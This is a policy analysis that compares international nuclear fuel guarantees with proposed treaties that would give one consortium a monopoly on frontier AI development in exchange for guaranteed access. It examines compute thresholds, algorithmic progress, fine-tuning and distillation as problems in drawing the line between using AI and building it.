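Interest in guarantees revived after Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz became public in 2002. *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Glaser, 2009) describes the debate that followed as largely a response to the risk that more countries would acquire such plants. In June 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, appointed experts to look for alternatives to national ownership. Their report, *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (IAEA, 2005), put forward five approaches. The mildest was to strengthen the market through long-term contracts, and the most ambitious was a fuel cycle under much stronger international arrangements. The others included IAEA-backed supply guarantees and jointly owned plants.

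Governments mostly chose to stockpile uranium. In late 2010, Russia filled a reserve at Angarsk in Siberia with 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, in the form of uranium hexafluoride. The reserve is worth roughly $250 million, according to the IAEA, and Russia pays for storage, security and inspection. NTI, an American non-profit group that works on nuclear security, says the stock is equivalent to two full loads for a typical large reactor.

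The IAEA's own bank holds another 90 tonnes at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. The IAEA estimates that this would power a large city for three years. Donors including the United States, the European Union, Kuwait and NTI gave $150 million to set up the bank and run it for twenty years, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA fuel bank begins operation*.

A country that wanted fuel from Kazakhstan would go through these steps:

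1. It must have lost its supply through exceptional circumstances, and be unable to replace it on the market, from another government or by any other means.
2. It must have a safeguards agreement in force that covers all its peaceful nuclear activities. The IAEA's latest annual findings must show no diversion of nuclear material, and its Board must not be considering any safeguards problem in that country.
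3. It applies to the Director General, who decides whether it qualifies without having to ask the Board again.
4. It signs a supply agreement. The uranium may only become fuel for a power reactor, and the country may not enrich it further, reprocess it or pass it on without the IAEA's consent.
5. It pays in advance, at the market price. The IAEA ships the cylinders and uses the money to restock.

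Angarsk works similarly. A country applies to the IAEA, whose Director General can call on Russia to release the uranium, and the country pays the spot price. The reserve covers only disruptions that are neither technical nor commercial, as World Nuclear News' *Russian nuclear fuel reserve in place* (2010) explains, so in practice the cause has to be political. Russia has committed in advance to issuing the export licence.

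Nobody has drawn on the Kazakh reserve since it opened in December 2019, according to the plant's operator, cited in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. There is no public record of a withdrawal from Angarsk either. Probably the market has met countries' needs and the release procedure remains untested, though the reserves might instead be discouraging suppliers from cutting anyone off.

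Under their current rules, the reserves would probably not have helped in any of the four earlier cut-offs. In 1974 American capacity was short for commercial reasons, which the Angarsk reserve does not cover. Canada's customers in 1977 lacked natural uranium, which neither reserve holds, and they could buy it elsewhere. India would have failed the safeguards condition. Iran had safeguards in the 1980s but no working power reactor to fuel, and once it had one, its disputes with the IAEA disqualified it. The reserves suit a country with a clean record and an ordinary reactor whose supplier cuts it off over an unrelated dispute.

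The Angarsk reserve is in Russia, so it protects a country against the politics of every supplier except Russia. The IAEA's reserve is in Kazakhstan, which has no ocean port, so the agency had to arrange transit through Russia and China. Someone also has to make the low-enriched uranium into fuel assemblies that fit a particular reactor, and neither reserve guarantees that.

### Why many countries would not promise to stop

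Some early proposals offered fuel guarantees only to countries that would forgo enrichment. In February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that the leading exporters ensure fuel for countries that renounced enrichment, and refuse enrichment equipment to any country that did not already have a full-scale working plant. Six supplier governments proposed a milder scheme in 2006, for countries that chose to buy fuel rather than develop enrichment technology. Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, opposed any such condition.

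Most of the countries that objected had no plans to enrich uranium. Their objection was partly about equality. The NPT already divides its members into those with nuclear weapons and those without, and Bush's proposal would have added a second division between countries like Japan and the Netherlands, which had enrichment plants, and countries like Egypt, which would never be allowed one. They also regarded enrichment as part of their right to peaceful nuclear energy under Article IV. And they would have gained little in exchange for permanently giving up that right, because they could already buy fuel on the market. The guarantee only insured them against an unlikely loss of supply, and the suppliers would have judged whether they still deserved it.

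The reserves' sponsors dropped the condition. The terms for the Angarsk reserve, as NTI quotes them, protect the "inalienable right of all states to develop all aspects of nuclear science". Even so, eight members of the IAEA's Board, including Brazil, Argentina, Egypt and South Africa, voted against the reserve in November 2009. Nobody voted against the Kazakh bank a year later, but six members abstained. The opponents feared that suppliers would use a reserve to argue that no other country needed its own plant.

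The fuel banks are therefore a precedent for only half of an access bargain. They offer supply, but their sponsors had dropped the requirement that countries give up fuel production by the time the Board approved them. An AI consortium would have to restore that requirement and have other countries give up frontier AI development.

### Those who renounced enrichment and those who refused

The 1974 closure affected Brazil directly, because the contracts for its second and third reactors were among the conditional ones. In June 1975 its military government agreed to buy up to eight reactors from West Germany, along with enrichment technology. The German process never worked commercially. The Brazilian navy developed centrifuges in secret and announced its success in 1987. A civilian plant opened at Resende in 2006, but Brazil still buys part of its enrichment abroad. The American decision was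 only one cause, since Brazil's generals already wanted technological independence and the navy wanted a nuclear-powered submarine, but it gave them a good argument for enriching uranium at home.

Iran is the hardest case for guaranteed supply. Russia fuels its one power reactor, at Bushehr, yet by the early 2020s Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, which is far above what a power reactor needs and can't be explained by fear of another Eurodif. Israel and the United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and a ceasefire followed on 8 April. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that gave them until 17 August to agree on the nuclear programme and the removal of sanctions, but they missed the deadline, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026).

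Iran's position had barely changed by December. Its foreign ministry said in November that it did not intend to suspend or reduce enrichment, as Sputnik's *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026) reported. The head of its security council also refused to send its enriched uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. On 5 December the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, still called the June memorandum a possible basis for talks. It is unclear how much uranium Iran can enrich after two rounds of bombing, in 2025 and 2026.

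The United Arab Emirates, by contrast, permanently gave up enrichment and reprocessing in its 2009 agreement with the United States, terms that Americans came to call the gold standard. That December it chose a South Korean group to build four reactors, which now supply about a quarter of its electricity. It spread its fuel contracts among companies from several countries and helped fund the IAEA's fuel bank.

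The Emirates gave up an industry they did not have, and four reactors would hardly have justified building one. They can also reopen the agreement if another country in the region gets better terms from the United States, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026).

Saudi Arabia may now have given them grounds to. It refused the gold standard through more than a decade of talks, and in July 2026 it signed an agreement with the United States that does not rule out enrichment. The two governments will first spend two years studying whether enrichment makes sense there. If they then agree in writing, a plant using American technology could enrich uranium to 5 per cent, and to 20 per cent after a further study. The United States has never transferred such technology to a country without nuclear weapons. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi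 Nuclear Deal* (2026), published on 3 December by AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, predicted that the agreement would enter into force later that month, although the Congress elected in November could still obstruct it.

Press reports describe a "black box" enrichment plant, which Americans would build and run on Saudi soil without showing the Saudis how the centrifuges work. This is a compromise between supplying a country with fuel and letting it make its own. The Arms Control Association doubts that the arrangement would work, because knowledge could leak through the joint study or through safety regulation, and Saudi Arabia could seize the plant if relations broke down. An AI consortium could attempt something similar with sealed machines that run its models.

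Fuel is probably not Saudi Arabia's main reason for wanting to enrich uranium. It has no power reactors yet, and an international survey judged its known uranium deposits "severely uneconomic" to mine. Its crown prince said in 2018 that it would follow quickly if Iran built a bomb. Saudi plans also affect Iran, which has long objected to restrictions that other countries do not face. President Trump has suggested that he wants Iran to suspend enrichment for 15 to 20 years, which will be harder to obtain if a Saudi enrichment plant might be under way in two years.

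South Korea has a stronger commercial case for enriching uranium than Saudi Arabia. It runs more than twenty reactors and imports all of their enriched uranium. Its agreement with the United States allows enrichment below 20 per cent if a joint commission approves, but Washington opposed this for years. Trump dropped that opposition in November 2025, as part of a package that included $350 billion of South Korean investment. *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines* (Park, 2026) reports that formal talks opened on 2 June 2026.

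The talks have effectively stalled since that first meeting. Ji (2026), in *Seoul’s deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington*, reports that South Korea's security office blames delays in the investment projects, although the text does not make enrichment legally conditional on the investment. So after some fifty years as a dependable customer, South Korea still needs American consent to start producing its own fuel, and in practice that consent has become tied to an unrelated trade deal.

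### How far the fuel record supports an access bargain

About thirty countries run power reactors, and only a dozen or so of them enrich uranium. Most of the others never wanted an enrichment plant, so their reliance on imports doesn't show that guaranteed supply satisfied them. Enrichment is a modest part of the cost of nuclear electricity, and a country with a few reactors would pay more to enrich its own uranium than to buy it enriched. These countries also kept the right to start enriching later. Finland and Mexico show that a country can manage with imported fuel, but they are little evidence of whether a country would sign away something it values.

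The useful evidence comes from the few countries that had a real choice, and it is less encouraging. The United Arab Emirates agreed not to enrich uranium, but it had no existing industry to lose and its agreement had an escape clause. Brazil and Iran refused, and South Korea and Saudi Arabia are trying to loosen the limits on them. These four countries are otherwise very different, but each had a reason beyond the price of fuel, such as a rival or an industry it hoped to build, that better delivery terms would not have addressed. More countries are likely to have such reasons for building frontier AI than for enriching uranium, because they stand to gain much more from it.

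The record does support the narrower claim that imported supply can be dependable when customers have alternatives. Ukraine, the clearest recent example, once bought nearly all its reactor fuel from Russia but stopped after the 2022 invasion. It could stop because the American company Westinghouse had spent years developing fuel for Soviet-designed reactors, and because Ukraine had stocks to use while deliveries grew. France was also an alternative supplier for India in 1982, as Urenco was for the German utilities. Under a development monopoly, nobody could lawfully prepare a rival frontier model in advance.

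## What existing plans for AI offer countries that agree not to build

Since 2023, researchers have published several plans that combine limits on frontier AI with benefits for the countries that accept them. No government has adopted any of them, and most are only sketches. None offers both a permanent monopoly and guaranteed access. One comes close to a permanent monopoly but includes little detail on access, and another has fairly detailed terms for access but is meant to be temporary.

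### Who would keep the right to build

The purest monopoly is MAGIC, a single facility proposed by Hausenloy and colleagues. Signatories would ban all other training above 10^24 operations, mainly by ordering cloud-computing companies to refuse larger jobs. Almost all AI developers depend on these companies. Companies could still build narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud. Every country could join the treaty, but for security reasons few people would work on the most advanced research.

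Forethought calls its project "Intelsat for AGI", after the international consortium that began running communications satellites in the 1960s. The United States would found it with Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, and they would hire one or more existing companies to train the AI. Other countries, including China, could buy shares and become members. A country that stayed outside and gave up frontier training could still claim some benefits. No other plan has separate terms for countries that neither build nor join.

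In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes institutions that could develop from one another over years or decades. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import large numbers of the best AI chips only if it followed safety and security rules overseen by an international agency. Any country that complied could keep building. Belfield also considers a partnership between the United States, its allies and their AI companies, which might eventually absorb the remaining private and national projects. China would stay outside, so only the allies would share this monopoly.

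*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes leaving development with companies. Member countries would regulate their own developers to a common standard, share the benefits, and cooperate to keep dangerous systems from countries that refused to join. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests a Frontier AI Collaborative, a public-private partnership that would buy or develop advanced models and distribute them to countries that the market serves badly. The paper compares it to Gavi, which funds vaccination in poor countries. The Collaborative would not have an exclusive right to build AI.

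*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty under which nobody would build frontier AI. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training above 10^24 operations for everyone, including themselves, and restricts research that would make AI more capable.

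A newer plan, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also relies on a deal between the American and Chinese governments, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. But it would keep several companies in several countries at similar levels, so that no project gained an overwhelming lead. Rodriguez and Cox describe a deal in which each country would regulate its own companies and the others would check, without a global regulator. This is nearly the opposite of a development monopoly, and it suggests that even people who want a strict international agreement may not want one body to do all the building.

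| Plan | Who builds | What others give up | What they receive | On what condition | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | One secure facility | Training above the threshold | Scientific results, later a share of economic gains; perhaps remote computing power | Signing and enforcing the ban | No end date given |
| Intelsat for AGI (terms for non-members) | A consortium led by the United States | Training above the threshold without its consent | A share of profits, paid access to released models, AI trade, sovereignty pledges | Verified restraint and no aggression against members | New terms within five years of AGI or by 2045 |
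| Frontier AI Collaborative | Existing developers, perhaps also the Collaborative | Nothing, unless access is tied to another agreement | Suitable models at fair prices, education, infrastructure | Possibly stricter regulation or limits on military AI | Not specified |
| Chips for Peace | Regulated developers in member countries | Development that breaks the safety rules | A choice of model access, computing power, training or cash | Following the rules and helping to enforce them | Not specified |
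| Secure Chips Agreement | Any country that meets the safeguards | Development without safeguards | Permission to import the best AI chips | Certified compliance | As long as the country complies |
| Allied partnership | The United States, allies and companies | Eventually, separate frontier projects | Limited access, after the United States | Contributing money or resources | Not specified |
| Superintelligence halt | Nobody | Training above the threshold and some research | Continued use of existing AI and supervised chips | Joining and accepting inspection | Until development is safe, perhaps decades |

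### What countries would receive

Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC's first benefits to be scientific. It would begin with narrow systems that extend the work of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and might find new medical treatments. Sharing a finished discovery with another country costs almost nothing, so every member could have it once MAGIC had checked that it was safe to release. A country that had learned to make a new drug could keep making it after a quarrel with the consortium, but it would lose access to a hosted model.

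General-purpose systems would come later, if at all. MAGIC would first try to match the abilities of existing models with designs it could prove safe, and would stop building if it could not prove them safe. Members might therefore wait many years for anything better than they already had. But they would get the safety benefit of the ban immediately. Hausenloy and colleagues think this and the economic gains would be strong reasons to join, even for countries with no access to MAGIC's internal research.

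The plan is weak on the details of supply. Hausenloy and colleagues want a mechanism for sharing benefits equitably, but they don't settle whether every member could use the general-purpose systems, what it would pay, or what it could do if the supply stopped. The most concrete offer, made in a footnote, is that some versions of MAGIC would include a "compute bank", a central stock of computing power that others could use remotely while its operators monitored how they used it.

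The MAGIC proposal also sets political feasibility aside. That is reasonable in a short proposal, but it leaves out much of what a government would want to see before signing. The proposal cites as a precedent the TRIPS agreement, a trade treaty on intellectual property, and credits it with allowing developing countries to obtain and produce lifesaving medicines. Members of MAGIC, by contrast, could obtain the products of frontier AI but could not produce frontier AI themselves.

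Forethought's draft treaty is much more specific. It offers non-members in good standing the terms from the British example: a share of the profits, paid API access, trade in AI products and a pledge to respect their sovereignty. It also reserves a tenth of the equity for all countries in good standing, promises that nobody will use the AI to persecute people, and offers a "fair share of newly-valuable resources", which it does not define.

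The draft treaty promises API access but lets the consortium decide which models to open, so the consortium could keep the best ones for its members, or open none for several years, without breaking the treaty. The draft also doesn't limit the price. Forethought's summary of the plan offers non-members "cheap restricted API access", but the word "cheap" isn't in the treaty text. The draft is also unclear about who gets votes. It makes votes proportional to equity, some of which it reserves for countries in good standing, but it lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only.

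Members, unlike non-members, would also have a right to buy frontier chips, which Forethought defines as Nvidia's H100 or better. The H100 dates from 2022, so a country outside the consortium could not count on equipping a modern data centre, and might struggle to run a large model at home even if the consortium released the weights. Forethought's plan therefore offers non-members hosted access and money but little help in becoming less dependent.

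O'Keefe would let recipient countries choose from a menu that includes subsidised access to frontier models, help adapting them to local needs, computing power reserved for running them, investment in domestic skills and facilities, and cash. He wants the likely recipients to take the lead in deciding what would make the deal attractive, because their needs differ and because some feel that nuclear benefit-sharing fell short of its promises. China may also offer them technology with fewer conditions. A global monopoly would remove that alternative at the frontier, leaving recipients with less bargaining power to get what is on O'Keefe's menu.

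Ho and colleagues give three reasons why private developers might serve poorer countries badly: their models may not suit local languages and values, their prices may be too high, and they may restrict access to stop others from imitating the model. An international supplier could correct the first two fairly easily. But it would probably have a stronger reason than a private developer to restrict access, because an imitator would weaken its monopoly as well as its sales. Ho and colleagues also question how much access alone would achieve. Countries need education, infrastructure and local businesses that can use the models, all of which would be expensive to provide.

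Belfield proposes offering chips, which give a country more freedom than hosted access because it can decide what to run on them. However, his two proposals, the Secure Chips Agreement and an allied partnership, could conflict. The agreement would reward countries that comply by letting them buy the best chips. Later, as the partnership absorbed other projects, manufacturers might sell those chips preferentially or even exclusively to it for a time. A country outside the partnership could then lose access to the best chips even if it had complied with the agreement.

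Even members of the partnership would not be equal. Belfield compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which a partner's tier reflects how much it paid, how much technology it receives and when its turn comes. The United States would have first access and make the final decisions, while allies would have limited access and could complain or leave. That may suit the Netherlands, which can threaten to withhold chip-making machines. A country with nothing the partnership needs would have much less influence.

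Under the halt that Scher and colleagues propose, the parties could keep using existing AI, develop safe specialised systems such as self-driving cars, and own AI chips under supervision. This would be the simplest benefit to deliver, because no supplier would have to keep producing new models. The halt is also the only plan here in which the strongest countries give up frontier training on the same terms as everyone else, which would answer much of the complaint about unequal treatment that many countries made over enrichment. The drawback is that nobody would get a better general-purpose model, possibly for decades.

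### What countries would have to do to keep the benefits

Under Forethought's draft, a country stays in good standing if it restrains its AI training and does not carry out cyberattacks or "other aggressive action" against consortium members. An inspector could check the training condition fairly objectively. The second condition is far more open to argument, since a member in a trade or border dispute might call many things aggressive.

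Under Forethought's draft, the consortium's members would decide whether a country is in good standing. This counts as a major decision, which requires two-thirds of the votes, but the draft doesn't specify what happens if neither side reaches that threshold. The rule protects recipients if they start in good standing and members must vote to remove them. But if countries have to win a vote to qualify, the United States could block any of them, because it holds 52 per cent of the votes. The draft does not provide for an appeal to anyone outside the consortium.

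A country that lost good standing would lose its benefits and be "cut out of any AI-related trade". This could amount to a general embargo if AI comes to play a part in making most goods and services. A country that refused the offer would therefore not carry on as before, so a decision to sign would be weaker evidence that a country found hosted access and a profit share an adequate replacement for building.

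The other plans use similar pressure. Hausenloy and colleagues would deny chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to countries that refused to sign or broke the ban. Scher and colleagues would allow only parties to own AI chips and factories that could contribute to superintelligence without supervision. Their halt also goes furthest in enforcement. As MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement explains, countries could eventually carry out narrow cyber or military operations against a facility developing superintelligence. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and colleagues work.)

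O'Keefe warns that if a country can leave the agreement and keep the chips and model weights it received, the benefits may help it build the systems it promised not to build. He therefore wants benefits that empower recipients but are "robust to their defection". The easiest way to achieve this is to supply only what the supplier can take back, but the supplier could then also cut off a country that has kept its promises. Belfield sees an advantage in chips going out of date quickly and being hard to stockpile, since buyers must then stay on good terms with the sellers, but this also gives a country worried about being cut off a reason not to rely on chips.

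Forethought's plan sets detailed tests and penalties for recipients, but no matching penalty for a consortium that fails to supply them. Founding members would have some protection against the United States, including switches that could shut down the data centres, but shutting one down would not help a non-member that had lost its service.

### How long the limits would last

Forethought's draft requires new terms by 2045, which follows from Forethought's aims for the project. Forethought asks for "at least a short-term monopoly", so that the developer can slow down at dangerous moments, and prefers to avoid locking in major decisions. Making the monopoly permanent would therefore change one of the plan's aims as well as its end date.

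The interim clause guarantees a recipient country another negotiation, in which it could ask for better supply or for the right to build. But by then the consortium might already have AGI, and the country would have gone years without training a frontier model, so its bargaining position could be much worse than when it signed. The draft also doesn't specify what happens if the deadline passes without agreement, so the interim terms might continue.

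MAGIC has no end date. Hausenloy and colleagues present it as a foundation for long-term regulation and don't discuss whether members could leave. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, a treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal is hard to leave, so a drafter who copied the plan unchanged might create a permanent monopoly without having argued for one.

Scher and colleagues want their halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest several conditions for lifting it, including years of success in making AI systems safe and a globally monitored AI project that proceeds cautiously. A consortium might therefore follow a halt. This order would help recipient countries, because they could negotiate supply terms while nobody was pulling ahead. But the plan doesn't give the later project a monopoly or require it to supply anyone.

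A few people argue for permanent limits. Finke cites the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who has proposed that humanity never develop certain levels of AI, which would imply an agreement with no provision for relaxing it. Under such a ban, there would be no frontier product to share. Work on sharing, meanwhile, tends not to assume a monopoly. The Oxford paper *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* combines redistribution, technology transfer and measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, and discusses what countries need before they can use such help, but it does not propose a single builder.

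### What a drafter would have to add

Forethought's draft is the best starting point, because it already defines good standing and lists what non-members receive. Forethought describes it as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. To turn it into a permanent monopoly with guaranteed access, a drafter would have to make at least five changes:

1. Replace the interim clause with a statement that the monopoly has no end date, and decide separately whether a country may withdraw. Leaving withdrawal out would invite a dispute about what the parties had intended.
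2. Turn the ability to buy access into a duty to supply it. The treaty would have to specify which models non-members get, how soon after members, in what quantity and at what maximum price. It would also need a rule for new versions.
3. Let countries in good standing buy enough modern chips to run any model they are entitled to hold. Otherwise a right to a domestic copy would have little practical value.
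4. Presume that a country is in good standing until someone proves otherwise, define "aggressive action", and give the decision to a body that the consortium's largest members do not control. Supply should continue while that body considers the case, except perhaps where there is strong evidence of a secret training run.
5. Set out what a country may do if it keeps its promise and the supply stops anyway.

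The first four changes are mostly a matter of bargaining. The founding members would lose some money, some freedom to withhold their best models and some of their power to punish, and they would want something in return. They might ask for permanence, since it would protect their investment from future competitors.

Failed supply is harder to remedy, because general treaty law may not help much. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention allows a country to leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the original circumstances were an essential basis of its consent, and the change radically transforms its remaining obligations. Finke thinks the rule might apply to an AI agreement if a country outside it gained a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories. A country that lost its supply would have a weaker case, because decades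 of interruptions to nuclear fuel supplies would make it hard to argue that nobody had foreseen a cut-off.

The treaty would therefore have to provide the remedy, and the most obvious one is to release the country from its promise not to build. But then the monopoly would no longer be fully permanent, since it would depend on the consortium's performance. The founders might also fear that a country would provoke a dispute over supply to escape its promise. To keep the monopoly unconditional, the treaty would have to offer something else, such as compensation or a working copy of the model that the consortium cannot switch off. Money alone would be a poor substitute for a country that could have built its own frontier AI.

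## Drawing the line between using AI and building it

An access bargain needs a line between using AI and building it. Inspectors must be able to check which side a country is on, and the country must be able to make full use of what it receives without crossing the line. The nuclear planners of 1946 could assign dangerous and safe activities to different plants, but an AI model can be trained and run on the same chips in the same building. A good enough model can also do some of the work of building AI.

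### Counting the operations in a training run

Most plans draw the line with a compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them set a maximum for a training run, one at 10^24 operations, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. MAGIC's limit of 10^24 is at the strict end of this range, and the 10^27 limit in Forethought's draft is at the loose end.

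These two limits would create very different monopolies. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download for free, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, according to Scher and colleagues. MAGIC's limit would therefore stop a country from training a model it can already download. The largest training runs probably use more than 10^26 operations, so a limit of 10^27 would affect only the largest projects for now. Companies like Mistral and Cohere could probably continue their work under it.

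Suppose inspectors must monitor a country with 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40 per cent of this speed. Together they perform 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second. They would need 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days, to reach 10^27 operations, and about seven hours to reach 10^24.

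Scher and colleagues assume 50 per cent utilisation and a less precise number format in which the H100 works twice as fast. These assumptions are more optimistic and closer to current practice, and under them the same cluster reaches 10^27 in about 116 days. Inspectors would therefore have months to notice a forbidden run under Forethought's limit, but less than a day under MAGIC's. To enforce MAGIC's limit, they would need to know before a run began which large clusters existed and what they were doing.

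Thresholds also leave out what happens after training. None of the legal regimes that *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews attaches any duty to running a model, even though extra computing power at that stage can substitute for training. The paper suggests that an ability that would normally take 10^26 operations of training might then need only 10^24. A country with plenty of computing power could therefore get some forbidden performance out of a permitted model. But running a model with that much computing power may take a large cluster that inspectors are already watching, as Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* (2026), so the problem may be smaller than it appears.

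### How quickly the limit loses its force

As methods and data improve, developers can train more capable models within the same limit on operations. If training efficiency triples every year, it improves 81-fold in four years, and a result that takes 10^27 operations now will take about 1.2 × 10^25. Woodward and Rogoyski use roughly that rate, and Scher and colleagues also assume a tripling, but newer estimates vary enormously.

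Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold algorithmic progress a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the rate is between 2 and 50. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* is at the low end, finding about 1.6-fold when the data and model size stay the same. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is at the high end. The table applies each rate to a result that takes 10^27 operations today. Using Scher and colleagues' assumptions, the last column gives the time that sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need to reproduce that result after four years of progress.

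| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Cost after four years | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 1.5 × 10^26 | About 300 years |
| Scher and colleagues | 3-fold | 1.2 × 10^25 | About 25 years |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 10^23 | About ten weeks |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 8 × 10^19 | Under two hours |

The bottom row is hard to believe, and there is good reason to doubt simple extrapolation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes in method, both of which help large training runs much more than small ones. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. According to Epoch AI, the older design needed 6.3 times as much computation as a modern transformer at 10^15 operations, and 26 times as much at 3 × 10^16. If much of the progress came from training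 ever larger models, a cap on size should slow it, and a small hidden cluster would benefit least from it.

However, the experiments behind this argument stopped at 10^18 operations, and the paper extrapolates from there to 10^23. Epoch AI also notes that models had recently improved without much growth in training computation, probably because of better data. MIRI's figure measures how quickly anyone, including followers, can match an existing ability, which matters more for a monopoly. The access bargain would also give followers a stronger model whose answers they can learn from. A drafter should probably plan for something like tenfold a year and not rely on a slower rate.

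The usual remedy is to lower the limit, as Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC to do. Forethought leaves the decision to the consortium. If efficiency triples every year, a limit that starts at 10^27 has to fall to 10^24 in a little over six years to keep blocking the same abilities. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the limit has to fall that far in three years. A country that had agreed to forgo only the largest training runs could soon, without any new negotiation, lose the right to train models of the size its companies sell today.

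A recipient country may care as much about who can change the limit as about the limit itself. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could lower the limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council, initially the United States and China, approved it. A recipient country would want a similar check that also gives countries like itself a say.

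### Limits on abilities, research and chips

Forbidding dangerous abilities would be more natural than forbidding large amounts of computation. Hausenloy and colleagues would let only MAGIC work beyond a "defined capability level", but would enforce this through limits on computation. Scher and colleagues would also prefer a capability limit, but reject it because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Testing the finished model would be too late, because the country would already have the weights. According to Barnett, the weights of the best downloadable models take up only about a terabyte, so a government could hardly prove that it had deleted every copy. Capability tests are more useful for deciding whether to pause a run that inspectors are already monitoring, or whether the consortium may release a model.

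A ban on certain research would deal with the erosion directly. Scher and colleagues would prohibit work that makes general AI more capable, and would restrict training runs above 10^22 operations to methods on an approved list. They think this is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and inspectors could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Forethought's draft has a narrower rule that requires a member that gets permission for a run above the threshold to show that it isn't giving its model the ability to "meaningfully automate AI R&D".

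Forethought's rule addresses the right danger, but it covers only the models that countries train themselves, not the ones the consortium supplies. Interviews with researchers are also of little use if a hosted model is doing the research. And a research ban restricts more than a threshold does, because a university that could never afford a large training run would still have to stop some of its work.

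Chips are the easiest thing to inspect because few factories make them and large data centres are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues would give each country 120 days to register every cluster with more computing capacity than sixteen H100s. They expect intelligence services to find sites with around 10,000 of these chips fairly reliably, but are unsure about sites with 1,000 and think sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They chose sixteen partly because such a cluster would take about two years to reach 10^24 operations, though that margin would not last long at tenfold yearly progress.

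Several small clusters could also share one training run over a network. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, shrinking the permitted clusters further, or having internet providers look for suspicious traffic. Each would affect more ordinary users. Chip controls also can't define the boundary alone, because an inspector can count the chips in a data centre without knowing what they are running. In the most workable version, the treaty defines development by operations, and inspectors enforce that definition by finding and watching chips. This may stop a country from training a frontier model from scratch, but a recipient country would start with access to one.

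### Further training of a supplied model

Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computation of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For a model that took 10^27 operations, 1 per cent is 10^25, a hundredth of Forethought's limit. Further training can also improve a model's abilities, as well as adapt it to local needs. Developers made the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, by training existing models further. On some benchmarks the improvement was as big as that from the transformer, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. In November 2026 the Chinese developer Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. Z.AI says GLM-5.4 matches models three or four times that size, as reported in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten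 Chinese AI model development* (2026).

A treaty therefore has to specify which training operations count toward its limit. If the total includes the supplier's operations, a recipient of a frontier model breaks the limit as soon as it begins to fine-tune. If the total includes only new operations, the recipient could improve the model a great deal without reaching the limit. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem with a separate limit of 10^23 operations for further training. That is enough to make a national-language version but not a major upgrade, and a cluster of sixteen H100s could reach it in about ten weeks.

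That limit is harder to check once a country has the weights, because inspectors would have to watch every cluster that could train the model further, including ones that are very hard to find. If the supplier keeps the weights and does the further training on its own computers at the customer's request, it can see the size and purpose of every job.

Both arrangements reduce the recipient's privacy. For any training run above 10^22 operations, the draft by Scher and colleagues requires a country to report its code and data in advance, give officials supervised access to the data, and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. A health service that wants to train a model on patient records might find this hard to accept, and a defence ministry would probably refuse. Sending the data to the supplier's computers is simpler, but it gives the supplier even more control over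 the data.

### Training on a supplied model's answers

Distillation needs only a supplied model's answers, not its weights, and can greatly reduce the computation needed for training. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97 per cent of the original model's abilities with about 3 per cent of the training computation. A compute threshold is therefore almost useless against distillation.

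AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training a model from Alibaba. Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors.

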